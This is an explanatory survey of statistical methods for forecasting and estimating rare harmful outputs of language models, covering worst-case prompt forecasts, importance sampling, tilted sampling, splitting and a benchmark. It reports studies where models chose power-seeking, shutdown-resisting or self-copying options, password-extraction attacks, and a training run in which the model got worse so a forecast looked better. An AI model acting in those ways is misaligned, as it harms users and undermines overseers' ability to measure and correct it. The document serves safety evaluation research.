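The third experiment involved ordinary use instead of attacks. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, which tells the model what role to play and how to behave. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for roles in fields such as sales, medicine and law. To test whether any would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose badly, they used 107 questions with two options each. One option was misaligned, meaning that the model would seek power, resist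 shutdown, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. Here p is the probability that the model picks the misaligned option, and a single pass through the model gives its exact value.

The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts of the highest p had an average absolute error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. Many of these forecasts were easy because some system prompt in the test set had already made the model choose the misaligned option. Where none had, the Gumbel-tail method's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18. When the researchers combined the model's answers to ten questions into one measure, the log-normal method had a slightly smaller absolute error (0.06 against 0.07), but the Gumbel-tail method's error was still smaller when measured in powers of ten.

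The log-normal method had one serious fault, which was that it underestimated the risk from the worst system prompt about nine times in ten on single questions, compared with 24% of the time for the Gumbel-tail method. These results all come from two-option questions written by a model, and Jones and colleagues warn that a model's choices on such questions may not match its behavior when it acts freely.

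### Ten points carry the fit

Only the ten riskiest prompts determine the line, however many the tester runs. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, estimating σ from the nine exceedances over the tenth-highest score gives a 95% interval from 0.57 to 2.2 times the estimate. In the worked example, this turns the forecast of 1.7% for 100,000 prompts into a range from 0.1% to 38%, and the forecast of 45% for a billion prompts into a range from 6.5% to 97%. These ranges are based on the most efficient way of fitting σ and don't include uncertainty about ξ. The published method gives no interval, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements they would like to see.

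For behaviour frequency, they drew 1,000 different test sets for each substance. Averaging the forecasts from these sets cut the error from 0.8 to 0.4 powers of ten, so about half of the error came from which prompts happened to be drawn. A tester with only one set of prompts can't reduce the error this way.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that the fitting procedure also pushes forecasts upwards, for two reasons. First, the plotting rule i/(m + 1) treats the top few scores as less rare than they are on average, so scores appear to rise too quickly. Second, the method fits log S as a function of the scores, although forecasting requires predicting scores from log S. When the points are scattered, this makes the line climb even faster. When they forecast from 44 prompts to 891 on a perfectly exponential tail, the average forecast equals the expected maximum for about 2.7 times as many prompts. This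 bias probably explains much of the excess of overestimates in the original experiments. It is easy to correct because it depends only on the numbers of prompts and points, not on the model.

Using more than ten points makes the line steadier but brings in more ordinary prompts, the same tradeoff as lowering the threshold in peaks-over-threshold.

### Prompts from real users

Schwarzer and Niekum also carried out the most informative later test. They took real ChatGPT prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection, and ran them through eleven open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They let p be the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, with no trend by model size. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about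 60.

The underestimates for every model are surprising because the fitting procedure tends to overestimate. The difference probably comes from the prompts. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a substance from a single instruction, so the riskiest of 100,000 may be much like the riskiest of 1,000. Real users send many kinds of prompts, and a small test set can miss a rare kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum built an artificial case that shows the effect. They told a model to keep a password secret and collected prompts that tried to extract it, of which 0.32% were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks 87% of the time, while a later set of 891 contains at least one 94% of the time. When the test set contains none, its ten riskiest prompts provide information only about the ordinary attempts. Fitting ξ instead of fixing it at zero doesn't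 solve this.

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, measure the forecast's error, and update the model to reduce it. On the WildChat prompts, a version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The training needs safeguards. In an early run without them, the forecast became more accurate partly because the model became worse, and the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%. The developer also needs a large set of prompts that includes the rare kinds, so the training doesn't help with kinds that nobody has collected.

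### Forecasts at the scale of real use

The longest extrapolation Jones and colleagues checked directly was from 100 prompts to 90,000, a factor of 900. They suggest that forecasts for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation, because the graph has logarithmic axes. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, which is about twice as far even on those axes. Each extra factor of ten is also another chance for a new kind of prompt to appear.

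The method looks more useful for comparisons, where an error that affects both sides partly cancels. Jones and colleagues tested it on a choice in red-teaming (searching for prompts that make a model misbehave). A tester with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many prompts or an expensive model write fewer, and wants to know which option will find the riskiest prompt. Across 223 such choices, the forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the options actually differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

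They also propose using the method after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far, refit the line as real prompts arrive, and forecast how much longer the model can run before it receives a dangerous prompt. This would replace one very long extrapolation with a series of short ones based on prompts from actual use.

No developer appears to have published such a forecast for a model it has released. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI estimates how common different behaviours will be by simulating deployment with realistic prompts, but this approach loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough. A Gumbel-tail forecast could start from the same prompts if the developer can compute an elicitation probability for each one.

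## Can harmful answers be made common and then reweighted?

Forecasting from the riskiest prompts requires an elicitation probability for every test prompt, and measuring these by ordinary sampling takes too many answers. Importance sampling takes fewer, because the tester draws answers from a substitute model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers often. The tester then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

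### The identity and the weights

Fix one prompt. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader counts x as harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability P is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

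The right-hand side is the average of w(x)h(x) over answers drawn from the proposal, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the weight. So the tester draws n answers x₁, …, xₙ from the proposal and computes

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ).

Each term has expected value P, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. This holds for any proposal that can produce every harmful answer the original model can produce. Naive sampling is the case q = p, where every weight is 1.

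Both models generate one token at a time, so the weight of an answer is a product of ratios, one for each token. Each ratio compares the probabilities the two models assign to that token, which the tester gets by running the finished answer through both models.

The best possible proposal is q*(x) = p(x)h(x)/P. It produces only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight then equals P, so a single sample gives the exact result. Building this proposal requires already knowing P, but it shows that a proposal should raise the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor.

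Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error accordingly. If the proposal answers harmfully with probability r, the squared relative error of the estimate is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D is the variance of the harmful answers' weights divided by the square of their mean. The first term shrinks as harmful answers become common. The second is zero if all their weights are equal, and it can be enormous if they are not.

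### A proposal that misses one kind of answer

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times, either by complying immediately or by beginning with a refusal and then complying. The table compares two proposals, assuming for simplicity that all answers of the same kind have the same weight.

| | Original model | Even proposal | Lopsided proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 99.99% | 50% | 49.99% |
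| Harmful, complies at once | 0.004% | 20% | 50% |
| Harmful, refuses first | 0.006% | 30% | 0.01% |
| Weight if it complies at once | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00008 |
| Weight if it refuses first | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.6 |

With 500 answers from the even proposal, the tester sees about 250 harmful ones and estimates the probability of a harmful answer as 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000. The relative error is about 4.5%. Naive sampling would need 5 million answers to be as accurate, and 500 naive samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

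The lopsided proposal also gives about 250 harmful answers in 500. But in 95% of runs, all of them comply immediately, and the estimate is about 0.4 in 10,000, which is 60% too low. In the other 5%, at least one of them refuses first, and its weight of 0.6 raises the estimate to at least 12 in 10,000. The average over all runs is exactly the true rate of one in 10,000, but a tester who runs the method once will almost always get the low figure.

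The data from a low run don't reveal the problem. The 250 harmful answers have identical weights, and the calculated standard error is only 4.5%. Testers often check the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which measures how many equally weighted samples the data are worth. Here it is 250, the maximum possible for 250 answers. The lopsided proposal even gives the missing kind of answer slightly more often than the original model does. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and warn that the observed weights can't rule out badly covered answers that the tester hasn't seen.

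The estimate is much better evidence that a risk is high than that it is low. Since it is never negative and is right on average, it exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound on the risk for any proposal distribution. No comparable rule gives an upper bound, which a developer would need to show that a model is safe.

### How many samples are enough?

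Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derived a general answer. For each harmful answer, take the ratio of its probability under the ideal proposal to its probability under the actual one, q*(x)/q(x). Average the logarithm of this ratio over the harmful answers that the original model gives. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the required sample size is roughly

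n ≈ exp(divergence).

For naive sampling, the ratio is always 1/P, so the formula gives 10,000 samples in the example, which would contain one harmful answer on average. The even proposal has a constant ratio of 2, so a modest sample is enough.

For the lopsided proposal, the ratio is 0.8 for answers that comply at once and 6,000 for answers that refuse first. The formula gives about 170 samples, but even 500 usually aren't enough, because the formula is only accurate when most harmful answers have similar log ratios, and here they are far apart. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replaced the formula with an exact condition for a series of increasingly hard problems. The sample size has to grow faster than the ratio for nearly all the harmful answers that the original model would give. Since 60% of those answers refuse first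 in the example, the tester needs many times 6,000 samples. Beh and colleagues also prove that seeing many harmful answers is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate.

Longer answers require more samples because each answer's weight is the product of its token ratios. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Over 200 tokens, the log weight then has a variance of 200 × 0.04 = 8. If the log weight is roughly normal, the tester needs e⁸, or about 3,000, times as many harmful samples as with equal weights. Over 400 tokens, the factor is about 9 million.

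The usual check on a reweighted estimate is to estimate its variance from the same samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this check is unsound in principle. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably look small enough, and that size, though astronomically large, is the same for every problem, however hard. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, and accepting the estimate if the average is below, say, 1%. They also give a counterexample to their own test. In the lopsided case, the share is 0.4% in 95% of runs, so a tester would have to repeat the run about 20 times to detect the problem.

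### A less safe variant as the proposal

Angell and colleagues applied the method to whole answers from language models. Their proposals are less safe variants of the model under test, made by adjusting its activations. A stronger adjustment produces harmful answers more often, but those answers differ more from the ones the original model would give, so the weights vary more.

Two techniques bring the proposal closer to the original model. Mixing draws each token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, (1 − α)q + αp, so that no token ratio can exceed 1/α. Switching has the less safe variant write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, so every token ratio after the switch is exactly 1. In the calculation above, switching after 20 tokens instead of running to 200 would cut the variance of the log weight from 8 to 0.8, and the factor of 3,000 to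 about 2. Switching works well if the opening words decide whether the answer turns out harmful, but it helps much less with harmful answers that open with a refusal.

That leaves three settings to choose: the strength, the mixing share and the switching point. Angell and colleagues choose them by the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal with the smallest divergence from the ideal one. Because the ideal proposal is fixed, this is the same as making

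Σ p(x)h(x) log q(x)

as large as possible. They estimate the sum by importance sampling as well:

1. Draw answers from proposals with randomly chosen settings.
2. Keep the harmful ones and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the random mixture.
3. For each candidate setting, compute the weighted sum of log q(x) over these answers, and choose the setting with the highest sum.

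The method thus picks the proposal under which the harmful answers found so far would have been most probable. Comparing settings requires no new samples, only computing the probability of the existing answers under each one. The researchers tuned the proposal on 10% of the prompts and used the resulting setting for all of them. Tuning can't correct the lopsided case, though, because a kind of harmful answer that never appeared in the first step doesn't affect the choice. Yang and colleagues also point out that tuning needs some harmful answers to start with, and finding them can itself be a rare-event problem.

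### Ten to twenty times fewer samples

The main test used the 313 harmful requests and five small models described at the start. Making 10,000 tries per request raised the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully at least once from 1.6% to 74.0%. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model. The reference probabilities for checking importance sampling came from the same 10,000 answers per request.

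With 1,000 samples per request, the importance-sampling estimates agreed with the reference for most requests. For every model, the tuned proposal had a smaller error than proposals with other strengths. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. That saving is useful but far below the factor of 10,000 for the even proposal in the example, so the real weights must vary a great deal.

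A second test used prompts that don't ask for anything harmful. It measured sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 leading prompts for each trait. One prompt asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted if it scored at least 50 on both. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait. The researchers chose prompts that produced these faults fairly often because they needed a reference to compare with.

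### Estimates below the reach of the reference

A reference based on 10,000 samples is a rough estimate when the true probability is near one in 10,000. If one of the 10,000 answers is harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from 2.5 to about 560 in a million, a factor of about 220, so agreement with such a reference is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate.

There are no reference values below that level to compare estimates with. Angell and colleagues left out every request with a reference value of zero, which by their own counts removes about 81 of the 313 requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 228 for Phi-4 and 257 for Olmo-3-7B. For a request with a true probability of one in 100,000, the reference would be zero 90% of the time and at least ten times too high otherwise, so no correct estimate could match it.

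The method still produces an estimate for such requests. For one request to Phi-4, the paper reports a probability of 5 in a trillion. Either the probability really is that small, or the proposal found only harmful answers that Phi-4 would almost never give and missed more common ones. The grader's errors make the second explanation more likely. With complete coverage, importance sampling converges on the fraction of the original model's answers that the grader would flag, including false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged even one in a billion of Phi-4's harmless answers to that request, the estimate should have been at least 200 times higher.

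The method also requires access to the model's weights, to alter its activations and read token probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend it to models that reason before answering and to multi-turn conversations, but they haven't tested either extension. In both cases, each importance weight would be the product of many more token ratios.

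### A test by another group

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared this estimator with their own method, which samples only from the original model. Their method generates many answers in parallel. At set points, it pauses to copy the partial answers that look likely to become harmful, discard some of the others, and adjust the weights to compensate.

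One of their experiments shows under-coverage in a real model. They generated stories with TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and used a program to score each story's toxicity. They tuned a proposal for stories scoring at least 5, then reused its samples to estimate how often stories pass lower thresholds. They compared these estimates with a reference based on about a million ordinary samples.

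| Stories scoring at least | Reference, per million | Importance sampling, per million | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 45 | 3% too high |
| 4.5 | 66 | 53 | 20% too low |
| 4 | 122 | 78 | 36% too low |
| 3 | 289 | 121 | 58% too low |

The proposal had learned to produce one kind of toxic story and seldom produced milder ones, so its estimate fell further below the reference as the definition of toxic widened. A developer who changes what counts as harmful therefore has to tune a new proposal. Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 15% of the reference at all four thresholds, and was usually much closer.

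In another story test, the event had a probability of 1.2 in 100,000, and 45% of the proposal's samples were toxic. Even so, the estimates from 40 runs had a standard deviation of three times the true probability. Naive sampling with the same number of stories would have given a standard deviation of 2.4 times the true probability, although most runs would have returned zero.

The estimator also did poorly on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. Averaged over five runs, it was 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. These events weren't rare, with reference probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, and naive sampling would probably have done better. But the proposal gave harmful answers about as often as the original model did, which suggests that the tuning had failed. The test comes from the developers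 of a rival method, so it is better evidence that the estimator is easy to set up badly than of how well it can perform.

### From tested prompts to unseen ones

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst-query risk for new prompts. Let F(τ) be the fraction of tested prompts with an estimated elicitation probability of at most τ. If new prompts come from the same input distribution, the chance that at least one of n of them exceeds τ is

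1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The researchers estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests described earlier. Their forecasts for the other 70% were close to the observed values at various thresholds, although both groups contained familiar requests.

The formula doesn't extrapolate beyond the tested prompts. For any τ above the highest probability among them, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero, regardless of the number of future prompts. To forecast a worse prompt, a tester would have to feed the estimates into a tail fit such as the Gumbel-tail method. The researchers suggest this combination but did not try it.

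### Rare answers from a chain of edits

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid building a proposal model. They borrow a technique from statistical physics that reaches rare answers by editing ordinary ones. It requires a numerical score φ(x) for each answer x, and it samples from the tilted distribution

p_b(x) = p(x) × exp(bφ(x))/Z(b),

where b sets the strength of the tilt and Z(b) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At b = 0 this is the original model. As b grows, high-scoring answers become more common, but among answers with the same score, the proportions stay as they were. A tilt therefore can't favour one kind of harmful answer over another with the same score, which was the fault of the lopsided proposal.

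The researchers can't sample from this distribution directly because Z(b) is unknown. Instead, they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a long series of small random changes to an answer, designed so that the answers visited eventually follow the distribution. Each step works as follows.

1. Cut the current answer at a random point and keep the part before the cut.
2. Let the original model write a new ending.
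3. If the new answer scores at least as high as the old one, accept it. Otherwise accept it with probability exp(b × (new score − old score)), and keep the old answer if it is rejected.

At b = 0.5, for example, a new answer that scores 4 points lower has a 14% chance of acceptance. The original model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the tester needs only the text and its score. In principle, the method works on a closed model if its developer lets users continue a partial answer.

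The researchers run chains at a series of increasing tilts and then combine all the samples. To undo a tilt, they divide by exp(bφ(x))/Z(b), so they have to estimate each normalising constant Z(b). Neighbouring tilts produce some answers with the same scores, and the relative frequency of those answers lets the researchers estimate the ratio between the two constants. Since Z(0) = 1, they can use these ratios to work out each Z(b) in turn. If two neighbouring tilts overlap too little, the ratio between their constants can't be estimated reliably.

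They tested this on TinyStories-8M, an even smaller story model, mostly with one prompt about a rhinoceros and completions of 100 tokens. They measured each completion's log-probability and its score on a readability index, which estimates the school level needed to understand a text. A very hard-to-read text stood in for an unwanted output, since the model is meant to write for small children. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million ordinary completions, which used about as many tokens as the chains.

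The chains estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could, for scores so extreme that the ordinary samples contained few or no examples. In the tails, their confidence intervals were also much narrower relative to the estimates than those from ordinary sampling. The hardest-to-read completions were strings of repeated syllables unlike anything in the training data, though the model assigned them fairly high probabilities. So the method can find a kind of failure that nobody had specified in advance.

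The accuracy of the far-tail estimates is less certain. Doubling the length of the chains changed some tail estimates by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues claim only the right order of magnitude there. At strong tilts, chains often got stuck on one repetitive text, and the researchers discarded tilts at which parallel chains disagreed too much. Yang and colleagues also point out that there is no independent reference for the deepest part of the tail. When they tried the method on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found no examples.

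Harmful answers would be harder still. A yes/no label doesn't guide the chain toward harm, because almost every edit turns one harmless answer into another with the same score. Dorman and colleagues recommend using a smoother score instead, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text, but this works only if the score rises as answers get closer to real harm. The chain also seldom changes the beginning of an answer, which often determines whether a safety-trained model refuses. In a 100-token completion, only about one edit in 20 changes any of the first five tokens, and such an edit is usually rejected under the tilt because it discards the text that made the answer score highly.

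## How accurate are the estimators where the true probability is known?

The tests described so far had reliable reference values only for fairly common events. Wu and Hilton built a benchmark for much rarer ones, using models small enough to run billions of times and an event that a program can check instantly.

### A benchmark with brute-force answers

The benchmark uses three transformers (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) with one, two and four layers. Each takes an input of 21 to 34 tokens and picks the next token at temperature 0. The event occurs when one particular token, the target, gets a higher logit than all 48,261 other tokens in the vocabulary.

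The inputs come from eight artificial distributions. One produces hexadecimal digits, and others produce jumbled English words, Spanish words or fragments of Python code. Another produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals. The most structured one imitates a spelling game ("A for American R for Return") and stops where the model has to supply a word. The tokens in every distribution are independent, so the text has no real grammar.

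The true probabilities come from the brute-force experiment mentioned at the start, which used 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs for each model and distribution. Wu and Hilton randomly picked 256 target tokens for each combination of model and distribution, from those with measured probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The two larger models had fewer than 256 such tokens on the hexadecimal inputs. Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. In that many naive samples, even a target with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear only 0.66 times on average.

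### Two methods that search for inputs

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. They reweight samples as in the previous section, except that the prompt is random instead of the answer.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the probability of each token at each position separately. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the target's logit changes as the input changes.

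1. Draw 256 inputs from the current distribution, starting with the original one.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit.
3. Average these scores over the batch and blend them with the scores from earlier batches.
4. Multiply each token's original probability by exp(score/T), where T is a tuning constant, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives the next distribution.
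5. Repeat for 256 batches, and average the reweighted estimates from all of them.

ITGIS scores tokens one at a time, so it can miss combinations. For example, if the model outputs the target only when the last two input tokens match, no single token gets an especially high score.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. It samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M(x)/T),

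where p(x) is the original probability of the input x and M(x) is the target's logit. It does this with a random walk like the chain of edits that Dorman and colleagues used. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a similar rule. The method discards the first third of the walk and reweights the rest. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposed changes from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, and they point out that any such search can become an estimator if the tester can compute the weights.

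### Two methods that extrapolate from activations

The other two methods don't need an input for which the model outputs the target token. The model computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in its final activation, then outputs the token with the highest logit. The activations that produce the target therefore form a region with flat sides, and usually none of the sampled activations lies inside it.

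Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) estimates the probability of landing in this region as follows.

1. Record the activations for n = 65,536 ordinary inputs.
2. Whiten them, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
3. Find the point of the region closest to the average activation, and call the direction towards it d.
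4. Split each activation into its part along d and the remainder.
5. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives n², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activations, and report the fraction inside the region.

Sorting the parts along d lets the program count the successful combinations without checking each one.

Suppose the model outputs the target only when two independent conditions both hold, each with a probability of one in 30,000. Both hold in about one in 900 million inputs. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains about two examples of each condition, but almost certainly no input that meets both. Recombination pairs examples of one condition with examples of the other.

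The method needs the two parts to be independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. It also works best when both parts contribute equally to the event. In that case about 1/√p samples are enough, or 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If one part alone determines whether the event happens, the method needs 1/p samples, like naive sampling.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. It measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on each input, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and calculates the probability that the gap is zero or less.

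### Results after a correction

For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Wu and Hilton score each method by the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0, and higher scores are worse. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate 100 times too high scores 3.6, and one 100 times too low scores 94. An estimate of zero scores infinity.

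Because several methods often return zero, Wu and Hilton first replace every estimate x with axᶜ + b. They choose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to minimize the loss. To limit overfitting, they score each target with constants fitted to the other targets.

| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | Factor of 14 |
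| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | Factor of 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | Factor of 9 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | Factor of 7 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | Factor of 5 |

The last column comes from the study's second measure, the squared error of the logarithm. The constant guess stands in for naive sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target. The guess is off by a factor of only 14 because all the targets lie within a factor of 10,000 of each other, so the best method improves on it by less than a factor of three.

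On average, ITGIS is the most accurate method on the one-layer model, and MHIS is slightly ahead on two layers and clearly ahead on four. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The results vary widely between distributions. On the spelling game with four layers, MHIS scores 0.55 and ITGIS 2.30 (lower is better), but on Spanish words ITGIS is ahead. On hexadecimal strings with four layers, even MHIS scores 2.08, not far below the 2.48 of a constant guess.

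QLD's accuracy improves with a larger sample but levels off below that of the search methods, so the independence assumption must be at fault. An error in the public code also reduced its accuracy. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is more accurate than the table shows.

They also criticise the correction because choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which a tester doesn't have. The table therefore shows how much information each method's output contains, but not how far the raw estimate would be from the true probability.

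### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu's own estimator uses multilevel splitting, a technique from the early 1950s that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It requires a score s that shows how close an input comes to failure. For rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where L_K is failure,

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × ⋯ × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

If each factor is one in ten, nine steps reach one in a billion.

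1. Draw N inputs and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth reach.
3. Discard the inputs below that level, and copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Change each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level, so that the copies spread out over everything above it.
5. Repeat until the level reaches failure, then multiply the fractions that survived.

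*SCARCE* (2026) notes that the number of samples needed grows with log(1/p) instead of 1/p. With N = 1,000 and nine steps, the relative error would ideally be about 28%. Naive sampling needs about 12 billion samples to be that accurate. The 28% figure assumes that the random steps make the copies independent again. Each random step also requires another evaluation of the score.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied the technique to networks that classify images or steer an unmanned aircraft away from collisions. If a network never fails, the method keeps setting levels closer to failure without ever finishing, so their program stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. Stopping early cannot hide a final estimate above that minimum, because the running estimate can only fall.

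Splitting can also miss part of the event, much like the lopsided proposal in the previous section. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that when there are several separate ways to fail, the samples can get trapped near one of them. Suppose scores rise steadily before one kind of failure, but another kind happens suddenly, from inputs with low scores. The early steps discard those low-scoring inputs, so the final estimate may cover only the first kind.

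Text poses a further difficulty because replacing one token can change the meaning of an entire prompt, whereas pixel brightness can change by a tiny amount. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton developed their benchmark, says that splitting could be adapted to the benchmark but would still require finding inputs that trigger the event.

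### Splitting applied to activations

Parulekar and Liu avoid both problems by applying splitting to activations instead of text. Activations are continuous, so small steps are possible, and the method doesn't need to find a prompt. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so it reaches zero when the target becomes the most likely token.

The method starts with 2,000 activations from real inputs. Roughly half survive each stage, so a one-in-a-billion event takes about 30 stages instead of nine. Within each stage, every activation takes 900 small random steps.

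These random steps need to visit activations as often as real inputs would produce them, but nobody knows the distribution of real activations in the tail. Parulekar and Liu therefore assume a distribution, called the prior. After whitening, they treat the 512 coordinates as independent, each following a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The prior's gradient moves the random steps towards activations that are plausible under the prior.

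The result is the probability of the event under the assumed distribution, so its accuracy depends on how well that assumption holds. The method can also include activations that no text would produce. QLD has this problem too, and both methods treat some quantities as independent when they may not be.

### A loss that stays finite at zero

To compare raw estimates, including zeros, Parulekar and Liu use the loss

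p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

with the integral running from the true probability p to the estimate p̂. The weight (t + ε)^(−α) is largest for small t, so errors towards zero can cost more than errors upwards. The number α controls how much more, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

With ε = 0 and α = 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, the loss is 2(√m + 1/√m − 2) whether an estimate is too high or too low by a factor of m. With α = 3, an estimate ten times too low has 100 times the loss of one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods, about 2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for an audit of catastrophic risk.

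The next table gives the average loss of the uncorrected estimates.

| Method | Equal costs (α = 1.5): 1, 2 and 4 layers | Underestimates cost more (α = 2): 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, splitting has the lowest loss on the one- and four-layer models and roughly ties with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD has the lowest loss on all three models because it usually overestimates. On one of the Python distributions with the one-layer model, QLD's loss of 5.3 at α = 2 is equivalent to overestimating by a factor of about 550. Splitting is less biased, but some of its estimates are far too low, and at α =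 2 a few of those account for most of its average loss.

The choice between them depends on what the estimate is for. An overestimate can delay the release of a harmless model or lead auditors to investigate a failure that almost never happens, whereas an underestimate can lead to the release of a dangerous model. QLD's upward bias doesn't reliably prevent underestimates. On hexadecimal strings with two layers, its average loss at α = 2 is 14,600. The loss from an overestimate can't exceed about 20 on this benchmark, so QLD must have underestimated some targets by a very large factor.

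### Search methods that find nothing

The two search methods rank last in this table but first in Wu and Hilton's. For the rarest targets, they often find no input on which the target is the model's top output, so they return zero. Wu and Hilton's correction replaces each zero with a sensible positive number. It also scales down QLD's overestimates, but it helps the search methods more.

The size of the search methods' losses in the new table means little because it depends on ε. At the value used for α = 2, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 3,000 for a one-in-a-billion event and about 30 million for a one-in-100,000 event. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the search methods' losses changed greatly, but the comparison between splitting and QLD stayed almost the same.

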